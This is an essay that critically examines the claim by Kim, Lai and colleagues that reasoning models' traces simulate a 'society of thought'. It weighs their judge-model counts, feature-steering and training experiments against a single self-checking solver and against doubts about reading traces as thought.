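A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies have trained some models to write a long passage of what looks like thought before they answer. Researchers call this passage a reasoning trace, and it often reads like an argument. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", its trace included a version with the word "deep-seated", an objection that the original contained no such idea, and a rejection of "cast" as too weak. The model then used "hurled" instead.

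Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models reason better because their traces simulate several perspectives that question and correct one another. They call this a "society of thought" and mention Minsky's society of mind as a forerunner. Minsky's agents were very simple, though, while these perspectives have personalities and areas of expertise. The same traces could also be described as a single agent checking its own work.

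### Counting perspectives

Kim and colleagues collected reasoning traces for 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. They compared two reasoning models with two ordinary ones, pairing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Both models in each pair come from the same base model, but only the reasoning model has learned to write long traces, through training that rewards correct answers. The researchers asked the ordinary models to write out their reasoning too.

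Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often each trace contained a question followed by its answer, a shift to a different idea or approach, a conflict between perspectives, or a reconciliation of conflicting views. The table shows how much more likely each reasoning model was than its ordinary counterpart to do these things more than once in a trace. The figures compare the models on the same problems and adjust for the length of the trace, because a longer trace has more room for these behaviors.

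| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 points | +45.9 points |
| Shift of perspective | +21.3 points | +37.8 points |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 points (not significant) | +29.3 points |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 points | +34.4 points |

In their main text, Kim and colleagues report the difference in conflict only for QwQ-32B. The difference for R1 is in their supplement, and chance could easily explain it. R1's traces contained about twice as many conflicts as V3's (3.2 on average, against 1.5), but hardly any difference remains after adjusting for length. This matters because conflict is the behaviour that most suggests several agents. Asking and answering questions is weaker evidence, since one person can do both.

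The judge also divided each trace into perspectives, then described the expertise of each and filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for it. It found about three perspectives in a typical trace from a reasoning model, and one or two in traces from the other models. In R1's answer to a chemistry problem it found five, including a planner, an expert who recalled similar reactions and a sceptical verifier. The perspectives in the reasoning models' traces also differed more from one another in expertise and in most personality traits, especially neuroticism and agreeableness.

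This behaviour was more common on harder problems. Each trace contained about six conflicts on graduate-level science questions, compared with about one conflict for every two traces on simple exercises with "true" and "false".

### Would one careful person count as several?

The judge's instructions listed words such as "wait", "but" and "actually" as possible signs of a new perspective, along with corrections, moves to another subproblem and changes from calculating to checking. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill, mutters "wait, that can't be right" and adds it up again would show several of these signs.

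Kim and colleagues print a trace in which a small model tries to make 14 from the numbers 3, 44, 56 and 66. The model first does four calculations, noting after each that the result isn't 14. The judge recorded four conflicts of perspectives in this passage, along with four questions with answers, four shifts of perspective and four checks of the answer. But it attributed the whole passage to a single perspective, so by its own labels the conflicts were not between perspectives. It attributed the next remark, that none of the combinations seemed to work, to a second perspective, though anyone who had just tried four combinations without success might say that.

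To validate the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the true numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.86. It attributed 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four. Every debate had between two and eight speakers, so the test shows that the judge can count speakers when there are several, but not that it will answer "one" when one person is arguing with herself.

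Kim and colleagues describe no control in which a single person corrects her own mistakes. The judge found only one perspective in some traces from ordinary models, but those traces contained too few corrections to serve as this control. Recordings of people thinking aloud while solving problems alone would make a good one. If the judge found three perspectives in one person, we would learn very little from finding three in R1.

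A human rater and a second language model largely agreed with the judge's counts of conversational behaviours. This shows that different raters can apply the definitions similarly, but not that the definitions identify agents. The personality scores have less support. The researchers used the debaters' biographies to check the judge's estimates of how widely their expertise varied and found a moderate match, but they describe no such check for personality.

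Kim and colleagues also used Robert Bales's scheme for classifying what people do in small groups, and some of these results fit a single solver better than a society. Antagonism, which includes lowering someone else's status, and solidarity, which includes raising it, mostly concern how people treat one another. Each averaged 0.00 instances per trace in both reasoning models. QwQ-32B's traces averaged almost ten instances of "tension", but that category includes expressing uncertainty. The traces also contained agreement and disagreement, but a person can agree or disagree with what she has just written. A group whose members were very polite to one another might produce the same scores, so this is only modest evidence.

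### Strengthening surprise

Counting can show only that conversational traces and good reasoning occur together, so Kim and colleagues intervened inside a model to test whether one causes the other. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can break these down into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, and see which texts activate each one. The team chose a feature that is active on words like "Oh!" and seems to mark surprise or realisation. About two thirds of the texts that activated it were conversational.

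They worked with a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that had learned from R1's outputs. It played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 such problems, strengthening the surprise feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening the feature also made all four conversational behaviours more common, and weakening it made them less common.

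The model and the problems stayed the same, so the change in activations must have caused the improvement. To check whether any disturbance would have helped, Kim and colleagues strengthened 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones. The conversational features gave 4.2 points higher accuracy on average, much less than the surprise feature's gain. The comparison is flawed because the researchers required only the conversational features to be active near the beginnings of sentences. Features for words that open a new step might help even if they have nothing to do with conversation.

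Even if the surprise feature is special, strengthening it may have increased dialogue and accuracy separately. Coffee can make someone both more talkative and better at crosswords without the talking helping them solve the clues. In one example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the intervention, it wrote a short paragraph and gave an answer that used 2.5 and 1.5, which were not among its numbers. With the feature strengthened, it tried one combination after another, as a single persistent solver would, until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

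The two accuracy figures are raw percentages, so they include any gain from writing more. Kim and colleagues estimate that a little over a fifth of the improvement came through habits such as checking results and setting subgoals. They treat the rest as a direct effect and don't estimate how much of it came through dialogue. One could compare traces that try the same number of combinations with and without the intervention. If both sets reached the target equally often, the extra attempts would explain the improvement, rather than the conversational tone.

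The researchers also report that strengthening surprise activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, even after they adjusted for length. But they used language models to describe these features and sort them into the two groups, and some of the descriptions look unreliable. For example, they describe feature 26139 as related to social interaction and community engagement when they present it as a personality feature, but as related to integers and their properties in their list of expertise features. The second description seems far more relevant to a number game.

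### Training on dialogues and monologues

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown. They rewarded it for correct answers and, to a lesser extent, for using the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Its traces also became more conversational, with more questions and conflicts, although the researchers hadn't rewarded this directly.

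However, the judge counts "this does not equal 14" as a conflict, so the model may only have learned to check its results. Reconciliation hardly increased, which makes sense if the model was trying combinations one at a time, since separate attempts don't need to be reconciled.

The researchers then tried giving the model 500 worked examples before the rewarded training. They trained one version on dialogues between two, three or four characters, and another on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of rewarded training, the dialogue version answered correctly about 38% of the time, the monologue version 28%, and a version with no examples about 6%.

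Most of the difference between 6% and 38% seems to come from having worked examples at all, since monologues alone brought the model to 28%. The dialogues and monologues covered the same problems and both showed correct solutions, so the remaining 10 points must have something to do with how the examples were written. The gap was larger in a second small model, with 40% for dialogues and 18% for monologues at step 150. In the first model the gap eventually closed, so the dialogues helped that model learn faster but did not make it much better in the end.

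But the dialogues differed from the monologues in more than the number of speakers. Kim and colleagues had a language model write both sets, and only for the dialogues did they tell it that disagreements can help the reasoning. One problem is to find the smallest sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. In the dialogue, the first character wrongly rules out the pair 2 and 7, the second points out that these numbers have no common factor, and the first admits the mistake. The monologue keeps the pair and goes straight to the answer, 72.

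A model trained on such dialogues can learn to notice and correct errors, which one solver can do alone. The experiment therefore needs a third set of examples, monologues with the same mistakes and corrections. If these worked as well as the dialogues, the number of speakers would not matter.

Kim and colleagues also found that training models on dialogues about Countdown helped them learn faster to recognise false political claims, which is surprising because the two tasks have little in common. But in this experiment they compared those models only with models given no examples, so monologues might have helped as much.

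### One solver or several?

In the rival description, a single solver tries something, notices that it has failed and tries something else. This explains why harder problems produce more conflict, since more attempts fail, and why a model that expresses more surprise does more checking. Kim and colleagues think the conversational behaviours help to cause checking and backtracking, which they treat as separate. That separation is doubtful because the judge can count the same remark as both a check and a conflict.

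Their statistics on accuracy do not favour either description. With the other behaviours held constant, answering questions and expressing agreement or satisfaction went with slightly higher accuracy, while conflicts and shifts of perspective went with slightly lower accuracy. This is some evidence against the idea that debate produces the right answers, but backtracking also went with slightly lower accuracy, so perhaps conflict and backtracking are both common in traces where something has already gone wrong.

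Of the four kinds of evidence that could distinguish subagents from a single agent, private information is the hardest to find in a trace. A language model bases each new word on the text so far, so whatever it writes as the chemistry expert is available when it writes as the verifier in the next sentence. In the split-brain experiment, by contrast, one hemisphere had not seen the dollar sign that was shown to the other.

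There is also no evidence that the perspectives have separate goals. The judge listed a new set of perspectives for each trace, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether any perspective kept a distinct goal across tasks as different as chemistry and rewriting sentences. The verifier and the expert seem to have the same goal, which is to get the right answer. The verifier therefore has a function, like the librarian in Lycan's face recogniser, but no distinct goal.

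Treating the perspectives as agents can still help readers predict the text. In the dialogues used for training, each character begins with a short profile, and a reader who knows that one is a meticulous mathematician can guess that he will want to check the arithmetic. Readers predict characters in novels the same way, but they can't work out how many people wrote a novel by counting its characters.

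Kim and colleagues say their goal is "not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one computational mind's simulation of such a discussion. They are right to leave that open, but both options assume that the trace simulates a discussion, and a solver who checks her own work need not be simulating anyone. Elsewhere they write, less cautiously, that the model "appears to reason by simulating internal societies". Their results seem to support weaker claims, that some feature of conversational examples helps small models learn and that a model which expresses more surprise keeps working for longer.

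### Should anyone read a trace as thought?

Both descriptions assume that the trace shows how the model reasons. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so training does not guarantee that the steps are correct. DeepSeek's researchers were impressed when R1 wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem, as if it had suddenly understood something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person says "aha" because her state of mind has changed, whereas the model has no such state. They argue that the only difference when the model produces the next word is that the text now includes "aha". Even if they are right that "aha" does not reflect a change of mind, adding it to the text could still change everything that follows.

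Their experimental evidence comes from models trained to imitate a standard search algorithm, whose steps a program can check. Correct steps were only loosely correlated with correct answers. Some models trained on irrelevant or nonsensical steps did as well as or better than models trained on proper ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to inferring that a model backtracks or checks itself from a trace that reads that way. This objection counts equally against describing the model as a single solver and describing it as a society. If it holds, it would leave us with the design stance, from which we can say that certain kinds of text make a correct answer more likely without saying that anyone is thinking.

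They also point out that DeepSeek gave R1 extra training to make its traces more readable, because an earlier version mixed English and Chinese. Some of R1's conversational tone may therefore come from this training. That can't explain the results for the small Countdown model, which became more conversational without such training.

In 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described other evidence that traces can mislead. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps in some leading open models' traces had very little effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions. A 2024 paper from New York University showed that strings of dots could sometimes replace readable steps. Kambhampati suggested to the magazine that a trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the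 words barely matter.

These findings show that many of the steps affected the answers, but also that we can't assume a perspective matters just because it appears in the text. To test whether the verifier matters, we could delete everything the judge attributes to it and let the model continue from what is left. If the model makes no more mistakes than before, the verifier's steps weren't preventing any. If it makes more, the checking was useful, but the same would be true if a single solver were checking its own work.

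Evidence from one generation of models may not apply to the next. Companies have released much stronger models since R1 and QwQ-32B, and the interventions used models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures in small, open models may not carry over to the newest ones, and the same may be true of Kim and colleagues' positive results. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed a well-known critique by Apple researchers, saying that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem it exposed. But that dispute is about how well models solve certain problems, not whether their traces show how they solve them.

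Outsiders would have trouble repeating the counts on the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw traces. After one of OpenAI's models solved a famous mathematical problem in May 2026, the company released a summary of its trace that two experts had rewritten using another model. If a judge found several perspectives in that summary, some might come from the experts.

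### When training might produce subagents

If a model contained separate agents, they might leave no sign in its traces, so researchers would have to look for them in its internal computations. A speculative proposal from 2022 describes conditions under which training might produce them. Suppose an animal that meets a predator must fight or flee at once, but learns only at the last moment how strong and fast the predator is. It would do best if one part of its brain had already planned how to fight and another how to flee. If each plan required a complicated search, evolution might favour two planners working side by side, and training might produce the same arrangement in a neural network. According to the proposal, separate subagents could also arise when a system's goals vary independently, or when it has to predict the interactions of many other agents.

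Countdown does not put this kind of pressure on a model, because the model gets all the numbers at the start and can try one combination after another. The proposal suggests a better test, in which a network plays a game but receives a crucial piece of information only in its last layer. Researchers could check whether the earlier layers had prepared two complete plans. Finding them would be good evidence of separate parts but not of separate goals, since an animal that prepares both to fight and to flee may want only to survive.
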